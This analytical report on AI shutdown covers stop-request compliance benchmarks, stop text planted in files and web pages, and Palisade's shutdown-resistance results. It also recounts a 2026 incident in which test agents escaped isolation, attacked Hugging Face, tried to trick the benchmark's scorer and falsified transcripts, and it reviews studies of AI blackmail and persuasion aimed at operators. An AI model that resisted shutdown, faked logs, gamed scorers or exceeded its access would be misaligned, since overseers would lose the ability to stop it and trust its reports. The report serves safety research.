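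The wording of the stop request had a large effect on compliance, but no single wording produced the most non-compliance in every setting. Qwen failed to comply with 27.5% of the production-failure requests on Terminal-Bench 2 and with 18.2% of the bare instructions to stop on SWE-chat. Telling the agent that the task was cancelled produced the least non-compliance in all three settings, perhaps because the agent then had no reason to finish. Some agents took the budget warning as a reason to hurry. For example, Kimi wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

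The timing of the stop request also affected compliance, but not consistently. On SWE-bench Verified, non-compliance rose from 0.3% for requests in the first tenth of the history to 1.2% for those in the last tenth, and more agents argued that they had nearly finished. On Terminal-Bench 2, Qwen's non-compliance rate fell from 21.6% to 2.9% over the same span, mainly because it treated late requests as less suspicious.

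Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. The researchers asked two other models to estimate the probability that each transcript came from an evaluation. Benchmark transcripts averaged above 0.9, even before the stop request. SWE-chat transcripts averaged 0.43 before the stop request and 0.79 with it included, close to the 0.81 that the same judges gave transcripts of real use from a separate collection. The SWE-chat tests therefore look fairly natural to the judges, although nobody knows whether the tested agents recognised them as tests.

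### The same requests without a signature check

The researchers had earlier run the same six requests on the two benchmarks as plain text, with no trusted operator, signature or check. Non-compliance was generally much higher than with the check. On Terminal-Bench 2, Qwen's rate was 47.5% without the check and 11.7% with it, and Fable 5's was 23.0% without and 0% with. On SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek's rate was 16.0% without the check and 3.6% with it. Grok's rate on SWE-bench Verified was 0% in both conditions, and DeepSeek's on Terminal-Bench 2 was slightly lower without the check, at 6.7% compared with 8.5%.

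The two sets of figures are not directly comparable. The runs without a check used one random position per task and request, while the main runs used ten, so each model gave about 300 responses per benchmark instead of about 3,000. Responses without a valid decision also counted as non-compliant in the runs without a check, but not in the main runs. For Terminal-Bench 2, the table removes this scoring difference by counting all responses that failed to stop.

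| Model | Non-compliance with check | No valid stop with check | No valid stop without check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 26.1% | 47.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 28.5% | 6.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 5.9% | 29.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 1.2% | 4.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 0.6% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 0.3% | 3.7% |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 6.1% | 23.0% |

Six of the seven models still stopped more often with the check. DeepSeek was still the exception, by a much larger margin, with its failures rising from 6.7% to 28.5%. Most of these failures were replies with no valid decision, so the more elaborate reply format may have caused them.

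It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from the signature. GPT-5.6-Sol obtained a verified signature in 6.9% of its Terminal-Bench 2 tests but stopped in 99.7%, so in at least 92.8% it stopped without confirming who sent the request. In the main runs, each request ended with a line describing it as a signed directive from the operator. That line alone may have been enough to make some agents stop, and anyone could add it to a forgery.

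### Requests planted in files

The researchers also hid the overseer's emergency halt in material that agents read during Terminal-Bench 2 tasks, such as data files, code and database results. The correct response was to keep working. Gemini stopped on 26 of 32 planted requests and Qwen on none. The models that most reliably obeyed genuine requests were also the easiest to stop with planted ones. *ShutdownMod* concludes that agents face this tradeoff when they have no way to check a request's source.

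That comparison sets one planted wording against the average of six genuine ones. The next table adds results for genuine requests with the same wording. All figures come from Terminal-Bench 2 without the check.

| Model | Missed stops, all six requests | Missed stops, overseer's request | False stops, same request planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 47.5% | 18% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 29.1% | 0% | 16% |
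| Fable 5 | 23.0% | 4% | 3% |
| Grok 4.6 | 7.3% | 0% | 47% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 6.7% | 0% | 16% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0% | 0% | 81% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 3.7% | 0% | 38% |

When genuine and planted requests have matched wording, the trade-off between obeying the former and refusing the latter is weaker. Fable 5 missed 4% of genuine requests and wrongly stopped for only 3% of planted ones, so it evidently used the location of the text as a clue. The samples are small, with 50 genuine and 32 planted requests per model. The clue may also be easy to fake, because the genuine requests appeared at the end of ordinary terminal output, and an attacker who controlled what a program printed could presumably put a forgery there.

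How suspicious an agent should be depends on how much harm it would do by missing a genuine stop request and by obeying a forged one. If a missed stop does 50 times as much harm as a false one, the agent should stop whenever the chance that a request is genuine exceeds 1 in 51, or about 2%. But if attackers plant 99 forgeries for every genuine request, that chance is only 1%, and the agent should ignore every request, including the genuine ones. Attackers can therefore cause missed stops as well as false ones by sending enough forgeries.

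A signature would protect against forged stop requests if agents relied on it. *ShutdownMod* doesn't test this, because forged requests appeared only in the runs without the signature check, and every request in the main runs was genuine. Since agents often stopped without checking, a forged request might well have succeeded in the main runs too. Agents could be required to check the signature before stopping, but then a fault in the checking service would cause missed stops.

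### Verified requests that agents still declined

Some agents confirmed that a request came from the trusted operator and still didn't stop. These cases made up 60.8% of non-compliant responses on SWE-chat, 25.1% on SWE-bench Verified and 11.4% on Terminal-Bench 2. But the published rates imply that agents failed to comply after only about 1.1% of successful checks on SWE-chat, 0.3% on SWE-bench Verified and 0.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.

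In one of these cases, Kimi verified a scheduled shutdown and then deferred it because its fix was complete but not yet submitted. Agents put the task first in 12.0% of all non-compliant responses on SWE-bench Verified, 22.0% on Terminal-Bench 2 and 25.8% on SWE-chat, whether or not they had checked the request. Doubt about the request was the most common reason on Terminal-Bench 2, at 38.6%, although few of these agents used the check that could have resolved it. Another model assigned these categories based on what the agents wrote, which may not reflect their actual reasons.

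In 18.5% of the non-compliant SWE-chat responses that the model classified, the agent agreed to stop and didn't ask for more time, but chose "defer" instead of "terminate". A human reader would have understood that the agent was agreeing to stop, but software waiting for "terminate" would not have detected it.

A signature shows that someone with the operator's key approved a particular message, but it doesn't guarantee that the message will arrive or that the agent will obey a message it believes. The study also begins after someone has sent the request. *ShutdownMod* acknowledges that an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking for a shutdown would score as fully compliant.

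### Stopping an agent through a web page

Text that stops an agent against its user's wishes is an attack if the user is honest, but could be useful if the user is a criminal. Lee, Kim and Park (2026), in *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, tested this idea with a benchmark, KillBench. They gave web-browsing agents 550 prompts that asked for harmful work, such as collecting personal details or scanning a site for weaknesses. They placed a stop text in the second page of each run, as a website's owner might.

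The comparison covered four kinds of text: a handwritten command to halt, a legal notice citing computer-misuse laws, a string of characters optimised against a different model, and AutoGuard. A learning procedure produced AutoGuard by searching for wording that would lead an agent to judge its own task illegitimate.

Many agents refuse harmful tasks before they see any stop text, so the main measure leaves those runs out. For example, if an agent refuses 60 of 100 tasks before seeing the text and halts after reading it in 20 of the other 40, the rate is 50%. On this measure, AutoGuard averaged 47.1%, the command 46.3%, the legal notice 22.6% and the optimised string 3.7%. Results varied widely between models. AutoGuard stopped one version of Grok-4.3 in 98% of cases, while the average for Gemma4 across all four texts was 8.9%.

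The rates are upper limits for real websites, because every test agent that hadn't already refused saw the text, while a real agent might skip that page or cut the text out. A determined user could also tell the agent to ignore stop signals in web pages. When Lee and colleagues gave their test agents such instructions, AutoGuard's rate fell to 16.4% and the command's to 7.7%. They ran each combination only once, so small differences between methods mean little.

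Harmless agents stopped as well. GPT-5.2 completed 78.7% of 250 legitimate tasks without any stop text. It completed 22.0% with AutoGuard on the page, 1.6% with the legal notice and 0.8% with the command. If a website had 1,000 agent visits, 10 of them malicious, then at GPT-5.2's rates AutoGuard would stop about 5 malicious agents on first reading and prevent harmless agents from completing about 560 tasks.

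Anyone who can write something an agent will read can use the same channel. A shop could put a stop text in a product description to halt a rival's price-comparison agent, and an intruder could plant one in the logs that a security agent inspects. Developers therefore have good reason to train agents to ignore such text, but that training would also disable the website owner's kill switch. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the switch would have to survive those defences, and they regard it as a stopgap until websites and agents have an authenticated channel for such instructions.

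### Palisade's experiments and the dispute over instructions

In Palisade Research's experiments (the maths tests by Schlatter and colleagues described in the last section), the models read a shutdown notice partway through a task, and three of the thirteen usually resisted. The experiments were not about forged notices, and most of the argument since has been about whether the instructions were clear.

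Wording made a large difference for Grok 4, the model that resisted shutdown most. According to Thorstad, telling Grok to comply even if this interrupted its task lowered resistance only from 72% to 67%, but giving shutdown priority over every other instruction lowered it to 2%. Yet Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports that resistance rose from 93% to 97% under stricter wording. News Ghana's *Advanced AI Systems Display Self Preservation Tendencies* attributes the 97% to placing the command in the system prompt, the standing instructions that developers give a model. If that is right, the instruction was less effective in the system prompt, where it is supposed to carry more authority.

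The Google DeepMind team that had eliminated resistance with clearer instructions argued that ambiguity had caused it. Thorstad recounts that resistance also disappeared when the team told the models that a more capable system would replace them, which is hard to reconcile with a strong wish to survive. But TRT World's *Advanced AI models show “survival-like” behaviours, researchers warn* reports that Palisade saw more resistance after telling models they would never run again. Palisade's researchers thought that survival behaviour and unclear instructions couldn't be the whole explanation.

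The ambiguity argument is persuasive for this test. The models had an instruction to finish some problems and a notice that would prevent them from doing so, and a model trained to complete tasks might put the problems first without caring about its survival. This is only partly reassuring for an operator, because agents in *ShutdownMod* also put unfinished work first, in some cases after verifying a plain order to stop. An operator in an emergency also may not have time to find the wording that works best for a given model.

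### A stop that does not need the agent's agreement

When the halt depends on the agent's reply, testers have to measure how reliably the agent halts after receiving a stop request, and even a perfect record supports only a limited claim. Fable 5 had no non-compliant responses in 3,000 tests on Terminal-Bench 2. If the tests were independent, its true non-compliance rate would be below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. But the tests came from only 50 tasks, and if the outcome depended entirely on the task, that limit would rise to about 6%. Neither figure applies to new kinds of work or a later version of the model.

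A mechanism outside the agent can end the process, cut its power or refuse its actions, whether or not the agent accepts the request. Ordinary code can then check the signature on every stop request, as SoundGate does for approvals and rejections. Engineers can prove that this code accepts every valid signature and rejects every invalid one, as long as the signature scheme is sound and nobody has stolen the key. At this step, reducing missed stops no longer increases false stops, or vice versa. A stop request hidden in a data file has no effect on the mechanism, which doesn't read data files.

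In the invented example from the first section, 84,645 of 100,000 dangerous cases reached an almost perfect mechanism. If the last step instead relied on agents that stopped as often as the seven models did on Terminal-Bench 2, about 8,200 of those cases would continue. With Gemini alone, about 1,000 would continue, so how well this works depends heavily on the model. The calculation also assumes that agents behave in dangerous cases as they did in routine coding tasks, and an agent with a reason to resist might do much worse.

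The proof still assumes that the agent cannot alter the mechanism, directly or with another agent's help. It also does not cover damage from the stop itself. Killing a process in the middle of a database update may corrupt the data, while an agent that cooperates can finish the update or undo it.

An installation could combine the two approaches by asking the agent to stop and ending its process after, say, 30 seconds. The agent's cooperation would make the stop cleaner, but the proof would depend only on the timer and the outside mechanism, and its deadline would be 30 seconds later. A hostile agent could use that time to do further harm, so the gate should block its outside actions as soon as the request arrives, except for the few needed for cleanup.

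## The 2026 OpenAI–Hugging Face incident: what staff saw and when they stopped the agents

A stop mechanism outside the agent is useful only if somebody triggers it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI ran the agents in its own research environment and could presumably have stopped them on any day. Its staff noticed the first warning signs in late May but did not start stopping the agents until 19 July, six days after the intrusion had ended.

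Most of the evidence comes from two reports published on 26 August 2026. OpenAI's technical report gives a detailed timeline. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the agents did and why. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI under control.

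The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 transcripts, the records of what each agent thought and did. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so AI agents did most of the reading. These reading agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and the investigators found that it made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. The investigators could not run the main model themselves. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. Their investigation did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or its handling of the incident, so the account of what staff saw and decided relies almost entirely on OpenAI's own statements.

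### What the agents did

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which they must use a known flaw in a program to retrieve hidden data. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some tasks are probably impossible. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and without internet access, but all could install software from Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI hosted for its research systems. Agents discovered that they could use the store to leave messages for each other and to reach the internet.

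Wijk and colleagues count about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most were trying to learn how the benchmark's scorer worked so that they could trick it. According to OpenAI, agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

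The agents developed stop signals of their own and, within a few days, ran into problems with both silence and forgery. They posted "HOLD" and "VETO" to restrain each other and "GO" to authorise an action. One agent allowed about 40 seconds for vetoes to a risky proposal, got no reply and went ahead. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages, and at least 19 posted keys for checking signatures. But Wijk and colleagues found an agent that acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

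### What staff saw and decided

All times and dates below are in UTC and follow the technical report. (OpenAI's blog post lists the rebuilding of Artifactory under 8 July, but the technical report dates it to 6 July, as do Wijk and colleagues.)

| Date | What was visible | To whom | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using a message board, and forbidden internet access | An internal OpenAI team | No stop reported |
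| 27 June | An alert about scanning of the internal network, traced to an ExploitGym run | On-call response staff | Stopping the run not required |
| 5 July | An outage, then signs that agents had taken over Artifactory | Incident responders | Take Artifactory offline, revoke the agents' credentials and rebuild |
| 7 July | The repairs, but not the importance of the message board | Leaders of the response | OpenAI resumes cyber evaluations |
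| 11–13 July | The intrusion | Hugging Face | Hugging Face cuts off access on 13 July |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face's public notice of an intrusion | OpenAI, as a customer | Ask whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual use of Artifactory credentials | OpenAI's security staff | Begin stopping ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Block ExploitGym completely and inform Hugging Face |

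### Warnings in May and June

The internal team made its observation in late May, about six weeks before the intrusion, so detection, the first link in the stop-signal channel, had worked at least once. But OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders who dealt with the July outage did not know about the message board or understand its significance. The observation either never reached anyone with the authority to stop the agents or did not seem serious enough to pass on. This delay belongs to the decision link, because an observer who cannot order a stop has to persuade someone who can.

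The alert of 27 June reached people who had a say in whether to stop the run. Agents had gained administrator access to Artifactory the evening before. The on-call staff connected the alert to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a route through the network. They advised that stopping the run "was not required". OpenAI doesn't give their reasons, but one may be that a test of hacking ability produces activity that looks like hacking, so an alarm during such a test is weaker evidence of a problem than the same alarm elsewhere. Investigators later found that the agents kept their administrator access until 4 July and used it to install their own software in Artifactory.

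Nobody sent a stop signal on either occasion, so even a perfectly verified halt would have changed nothing, and the shutdown property would have held vacuously.

It is less clear whether stopping the run on 27 June would have prevented the intrusion. The agents that attacked Hugging Face started on 7 July or later, and they got out through a different flaw in Artifactory. A pause in June would have helped only if staff had used it to learn what the agents were doing and why. Staff would have had two weeks before agents first stole data from Hugging Face, which seems long enough for a serious investigation.

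### The decision to resume

Staff noticed the problem again on 5 July, largely by luck. The agents had sent Artifactory so much traffic that it crashed late on 4 July, and staff repairing it found an unauthorised user and other signs of a takeover. Agents that generated less traffic might have continued unnoticed. This time responders acted quickly. They opened a security incident at 19:50 on 5 July, took the damaged system offline, and had a new one running by 01:16 the next morning. OpenAI also paused some evaluations, according to Wijk and colleagues. Each step of the response worked, and a better way to halt the agents would have added little.

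OpenAI resumed the evaluations on 7 July. The first agents in the investigators' dataset started at about 21:00 that day. About three hours later, at 00:06 on 8 July, an agent reached the internet through the rebuilt Artifactory.

This exposes an assumption that a shutdown proof doesn't cover at all. The proved formula requires the system to halt within δ of a signal, but a system that halts for one second and then starts again satisfies it. A stronger property would be:

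□ ( halted ⇒ ( halted W cleared ) )

The W stands for "weak until", which means that the system stays halted until "cleared" becomes true, or forever if it never does. Engineers could verify a lock that enforces this. But if "cleared" only means that an authorised person has approved a restart, the formula was also true in July, because OpenAI approved the restart. For a stop to last long enough, people must also withhold approval until they understand the cause. This is an assumption about their judgment, separate from the assumption that they will send the stop signal.

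On 7 July staff understood part of the cause. They had blocked the flaw that gave agents administrator access and removed a password-like credential that agents shared. Rebuilding Artifactory also happened to erase the message board. But the causes of the agents' behaviour remained. ExploitGym still contained the unsolved tasks, which accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the later message board. During training, the research model had also learned to look for side channels to other agents and had sometimes been rewarded for breaking out of its assigned environment. A new agent could therefore rediscover the idea of a message board without any of the old messages, and one did so within a day.

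In fairness to the staff, nobody can keep a research programme stopped until they have explained everything, so a workable rule would need to specify what counts as understanding the cause. In this case, it might have been enough to ask why the agents tried to get out, as well as how they got out.

### Eleven days without detection

The agents had internet access from 00:06 on 8 July, and OpenAI's next recorded alert about them came at 12:03 on 19 July, eleven and a half days later. The whole attack on Hugging Face happened between those times. The first confirmed leak of data from its servers was at 04:38 on 11 July.

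For the timing condition in the first section, the time to harm H was about 76.5 hours, counting from when agents regained internet access. On 19 July, OpenAI took about 5.5 hours to go from an alert to the first stops. At that speed, staff would have prevented the leak if they had detected the problem within about 71 hours. Detection took about 276 hours, so it hardly matters whether a halt takes half a second or half an hour.

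OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the blog post accompanying the technical report, states that the company's chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning a model writes out before acting, did not run on these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. That would have been early enough if staff had responded as quickly as they did on 19 July, but not if they had responded as they did on 27 June. The estimate may also be optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring using what it learned from this incident, which makes the incident an easier test than an unfamiliar one.

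Other people's actions and an accident limited the damage. At about 01:30 on 12 July, many agents stopped at the same moment, including several coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process killed them, but do not know which. Activity fell sharply, but the remaining agents then stole more credentials and Hugging Face source code. Stopping most of a cooperating group evidently isn't enough, especially when the group's discoveries remain on a message board where the other agents can use them.

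Hugging Face ended the intrusion on 13 July by locking the agents out, but they kept running at OpenAI. One agent found that it had lost access, guessed that the service was overloaded and decided to wait. Between 13 and 19 July, agents attacked OpenAI's own research systems instead.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had suffered an intrusion. OpenAI, which did not yet suspect its own agents, contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its data.

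### Five and a half hours on 19 July

The alert at 12:03 on 19 July concerned unusual activity by accounts associated with Artifactory. Responders began stopping the active ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In the meantime, according to OpenAI's timeline, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as keys and credentials, at about 14:43. They took full control of an underlying machine at 15:59 and created a new administrator account at 16:48.

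Most of this delay probably occurred in the decision link, including the time staff needed to connect the alert to an evaluation. A verified halt triggered at 17:37 would have prevented none of these actions. OpenAI's timeline lists no new agent action after 17:34, so a faster halt would not have prevented any recorded harm either. However, the timeline includes only key events and does not show when the last run ended.

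The stolen secrets included credentials for the security tool that had raised the alarm. OpenAI describes no attempt to use them against the tool, but agents acting to avoid shutdown could have tried to use them to block further alerts.

Responders also had trouble sending a stop signal to every relevant agent. They spent the early hours of 20 July removing 22 administrator accounts and six groups of running software that agents had created. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all workloads using the research model's family. On 29 July, they found another version of the model still in light use and shut that down too. The obstacle here was an incomplete list of what was running.

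On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found a decryption key and software that earlier agents had left in Artifactory's storage, and used them to regain administrator access. Stopping the earlier agents would not have removed these files.

### Falsified records

Many monitors for AI agents read transcripts, so they can detect only what the transcripts show. The agents in this incident tried to falsify their transcripts, and developed a way to appear to run one command while running another. Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of this in at least 96 of their roughly 1,300 transcripts, or about 7%. They expect the true share to be somewhat higher because their automated search missed some cases.

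In one transcript, a command that should have printed "REAL" and then paused is recorded as printing "SPOOFTEST" without pausing. All the falsifications the investigators found were small, obvious tests like this one, and the 7% refers to transcripts that contain at least one. They found no agent that used the method to hide an attack, but they acknowledge that a more careful falsification would have been harder to detect.

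OpenAI gives a more reassuring account, writing that none of the tampering attempts it observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". This is hard to reconcile with the false output that the investigators found in transcripts OpenAI supplied. The investigators also thought that any scoring model OpenAI used would probably have read the same kind of transcript. OpenAI may be referring to a separate set of logs, or to a narrower kind of tampering. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, so they could not resolve the difference.

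In the cases the investigators saw, the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer that they expected to read their transcripts, although OpenAI's version of the benchmark had no such scorer. They rarely tried to deceive people. One of the most severe exceptions that Greenblatt (2026) mentions in a summary post is an agent that submitted a malicious code change with a misleading description. So for eleven days, OpenAI's staff missed an operation that the agents had made little effort to hide from them. An AI trying to avoid shutdown would have more reason to falsify what its monitor reads.

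Suppose a monitor detects 90% of dangerous runs when the records are accurate and none when an agent has falsified them completely. If agents completely falsify the records in 7% of dangerous runs, detection falls to about 84%. If the most dangerous agents are also the best at falsifying records, and they do so completely in half of the dangerous runs, detection falls to 45%. The share measured in this incident came from experiments with a new technique, so it is weak evidence about which figure is more realistic.

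The transcripts still contained useful evidence, because agents had to set up the trick before using it and the setup remained visible. The agents also often discussed the deception openly in their written reasoning, which they showed little interest in disguising. This supports OpenAI's decision to monitor reasoning as well as actions, for as long as models reason this openly. Another safeguard would be to record network traffic and commands on equipment the agent cannot reach and compare those records with the transcript. Anyone who claims that a monitor will trigger a verified halt should list the accuracy of the monitor's input among the environment assumptions.

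### OpenAI's account of its failings and its changes

On the same day, OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, and in its blog post that they "should have". In the post, it also named weaknesses in how it responded to and escalated early warnings as a contributing cause. "Should have" fits the evidence better, since the on-call staff had already identified the message board and the route through the network on 27 June.

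The changes address most of the links in the stop-signal channel. OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. The system is meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity being detected, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If on-duty staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that such an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI is also clarifying who may stop a run and who may approve a restart.

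The 30-minute rule is probably the most important change, because staff would need a reason to let a run continue, rather than a reason to stop it as they did on 27 June. If the rule had applied to the alert of 19 July, and the halt had worked at once, the agents would have stopped by 12:33, more than two hours before they read the stored secrets. The rule still works only if people follow it under pressure and the monitor rates the alert as severe.

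OpenAI is also working on a system that would end an evaluation if nobody answers a page. Shutdown would then depend less on an operator being available, much as Khan's watchdog rejects an action after a long silence. The system would not help when a responder answers promptly but makes the wrong decision, as probably happened on 27 June. OpenAI eventually wants shutdown to be fully automatic in severe cases, which would make it depend on the monitor instead of the responder.

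Each of these rules will cause some false stops. OpenAI gives no false-alarm rate for its monitors. If 20,000 harmless agents ran at the same time and the monitor wrongly flagged one in a thousand, staff would face 20 false alarms, and each might pause an experiment. After enough false alarms, staff may start dismissing alerts quickly to get their experiments running again.

OpenAI is building tools to find and halt evaluations by type of workload, agent or task, so that responders can stop them "quickly and conclusively". This suggests that the means of stopping evaluations were also inadequate. Formal verification could help more directly with these tools than with any other part of the response, once someone has decided to use them.

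### Excess permissions as the main fault

A different diagnosis is that the agents should never have had access to the things they misused, and that slow staff were a secondary problem. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents but gave them a shared package store with a connection to the internet, and many of them shared a credential for it. Some Hugging Face users had left credentials with write access exposed on the internet. If the agents had started with fewer permissions, they might not have done anything that staff needed to stop.

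OpenAI's response gives this view considerable support. It removed Artifactory from the agents' environment, restricted outbound connections and added separate layers of isolation. Tighter permissions also have an advantage over any stop signal because they work when nobody is watching.

Excess permissions explain only part of the incident. The agents used previously unknown flaws to gain administrator access, far more than anyone had granted them. Wijk and colleagues also note that agents could post on the main message board with only the permissions needed to install packages. Removing every unnecessary permission would therefore have left the board open to them unless OpenAI had also replaced the shared store.

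In the first section's arithmetic, fewer permissions reduce the number of dangerous cases, and better monitoring and faster decisions increase the share that people stop. Limiting the agents' permissions would probably have been the better way to prevent this incident, but permissions don't explain why staff who had seen the message board on 27 June let the run continue.

### The Medicare portal

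OpenAI's agents also reportedly accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June, nine days before the on-call staff decided against stopping the ExploitGym run. OpenAI did not detect the access until August, at least six weeks after it happened.

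## Experiments on AI influence over the people and AI monitors that send the signal

The agents that attacked Hugging Face rarely tried to deceive the people who could have stopped them. An AI that did try could undermine an assumption that many shutdown arrangements leave unstated, namely that contact with the AI does not stop anyone from sending a signal. Write m for anything the AI might say or do to the person or monitor in charge of the signal. The assumption is that, for every m,

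P(sent | stop needed, m) ≥ P(sent | stop needed, no contact)

The formula requires that contact with the AI never make a needed stop less likely. It allows an AI to make a needed stop more likely, for example by reporting its own fault, and to talk an operator out of an unneeded stop.

*The Shutdown Problem* (Thornley, 2024) states a related condition, that a safe agent doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing of its shutdown button. The formula concerns the effect rather than what the agent tries to do, so an assistant that its operator has grown fond of might violate it without trying to.

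Some influence is legitimate. Suppose an operator decides to stop an agent that is halfway through moving a database, and the agent reports that stopping now would corrupt the customer records and asks for 40 seconds. The operator should want to hear this if it is true, but if it is false, the agent is deceiving the operator. Threatening to reveal an embarrassing email would be pressure, which can work even on an operator who knows all the facts. Pleading that it is afraid would be an emotional appeal, which doesn't show whether stopping is wise.

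An agent's true and false reports may use identical words, so an operator who can't check them is in much the same position as a language model reading an unsigned stop request. An agent can also mislead by reporting only the true facts that favour continuing. Carey and Everitt's vigilance condition rules out deception that prevents a needed stop, but only experiments can show how people and monitors respond.

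### A robot that asked to stay on

In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?*, Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) had 85 people each spend about ten minutes with a small humanoid robot, planning a week's activities and answering its questions. The robot joked and talked about itself with some participants and kept strictly to the task with others. An experimenter in another room secretly controlled its replies. A voice over a loudspeaker then told participants that they could switch the robot off if they liked. In about half of the sessions, the robot begged them not to and said it was scared.

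Thirteen of the 43 people who heard the plea left the robot on (30%), compared with 1 of the 42 who heard no plea (2%). Those who switched it off took 10.0 seconds on average after a plea and 4.7 seconds without one. They took longest, at 14.4 seconds, when the businesslike robot pleaded, perhaps because the plea was unexpected. A delay of a few seconds matters little unless the harm is almost immediate, but a 30% chance that the person never stops the system would matter a great deal.

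However, the experiment is weak evidence about operators. With only 43 people in the group, the true share could plausibly be from about 19% to 45%. Nearly all participants were students, they had a free choice, and nothing suggested the robot was dangerous. Some who left it on felt sorry for it, but others were curious or afraid of doing something wrong.

A firm instruction might remove much of the effect. Horstmann and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which researchers told participants to give a robot increasingly strong electric shocks. Every participant went up to the maximum shock, although many felt uncomfortable. An operator with orders to stop a dangerous system is probably more like those participants than like students who could do as they liked.

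Participants also had trouble using the button. Although the experimenter had shown everyone how it worked, 35 of the 71 people who tried to switch the robot off needed more than one attempt, and 11 participants needed help.

### Blackmail in a simulated company

Horstmann and colleagues scripted the robot's plea, whereas in 2025 researchers at Anthropic tested whether AI models would pressure people without being told to. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, the researchers placed 16 leading models from several developers in simulated companies as autonomous email agents. Each model had a harmless goal, such as promoting American manufacturing, as well as access to the company's email archive and tools for sending messages and running commands. In some scenarios, the model could avoid replacement only through misconduct.

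LawAI reports that essentially every model was willing to attempt blackmail, corporate espionage or murder to avoid replacement or shutdown. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, qualifies this, reporting that the most powerful models attempted crimes in a very high share of cases, at least when they had reason to believe that ethical strategies would fail.

An AI that blackmails a manager who plans to replace it is attacking the decision link of the stop-signal channel. Models attempted this in the simulations, but the manager was fictional, so the results don't show whether it would work. A real manager might give in. But the threat would also be strong evidence that the AI was dangerous, and a manager with a working off switch might use it at once.

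These were also models from 2025. Two newer models, GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5, rarely failed to comply in *ShutdownMod*, which is encouraging, but they had no opportunity there to threaten the sender.

### AI against champion debaters

Persuasion is harder to recognise than blackmail. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 text conversations and 6,923 people. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a human or an AI, and rated it again. A control group chatted about something unrelated. The table gives the average shift towards the persuader's side, relative to the control group.

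| Persuader | Shift in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The 56 debaters, including four world champions, chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. None of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders in the first two experiments exceeded the AI's average.

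The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate ones. Participants also judged accuracy poorly, since the share of false claims they read barely correlated (0.05) with their sense that the other side had made things up. An operator given many technical reasons to wait in quick succession might not judge their accuracy much better.

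An agent that has worked with the same operator for months could also tailor its arguments to that person, but the evidence on whether tailoring makes arguments more persuasive is mixed. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites one study in which messages fitted to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive, and another in which personalisation had only a small effect.

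The fourth experiment measured how much of a £1 bonus participants donated to Save the Children after a conversation about the charity. Professional fundraisers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence over the control group, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. So AI persuasion can change what people do, at least when the action costs them no more than £1.

Most of these effects faded, and five to ten months later the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The fading matters for elections, but it is little reassurance about a stop decision, because the AI may need the operator to hesitate for only ten minutes.

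The participants were paid volunteers who discussed politics or charity with a stranger. They had no duty to resist and had agreed to talk, typically for 10 to 14 minutes, whereas an operator can refuse to discuss the matter. Knowledge of the issue gave a little protection. The AI led human persuaders by 7.0 points among less knowledgeable participants and by 5.4 among more knowledgeable ones.

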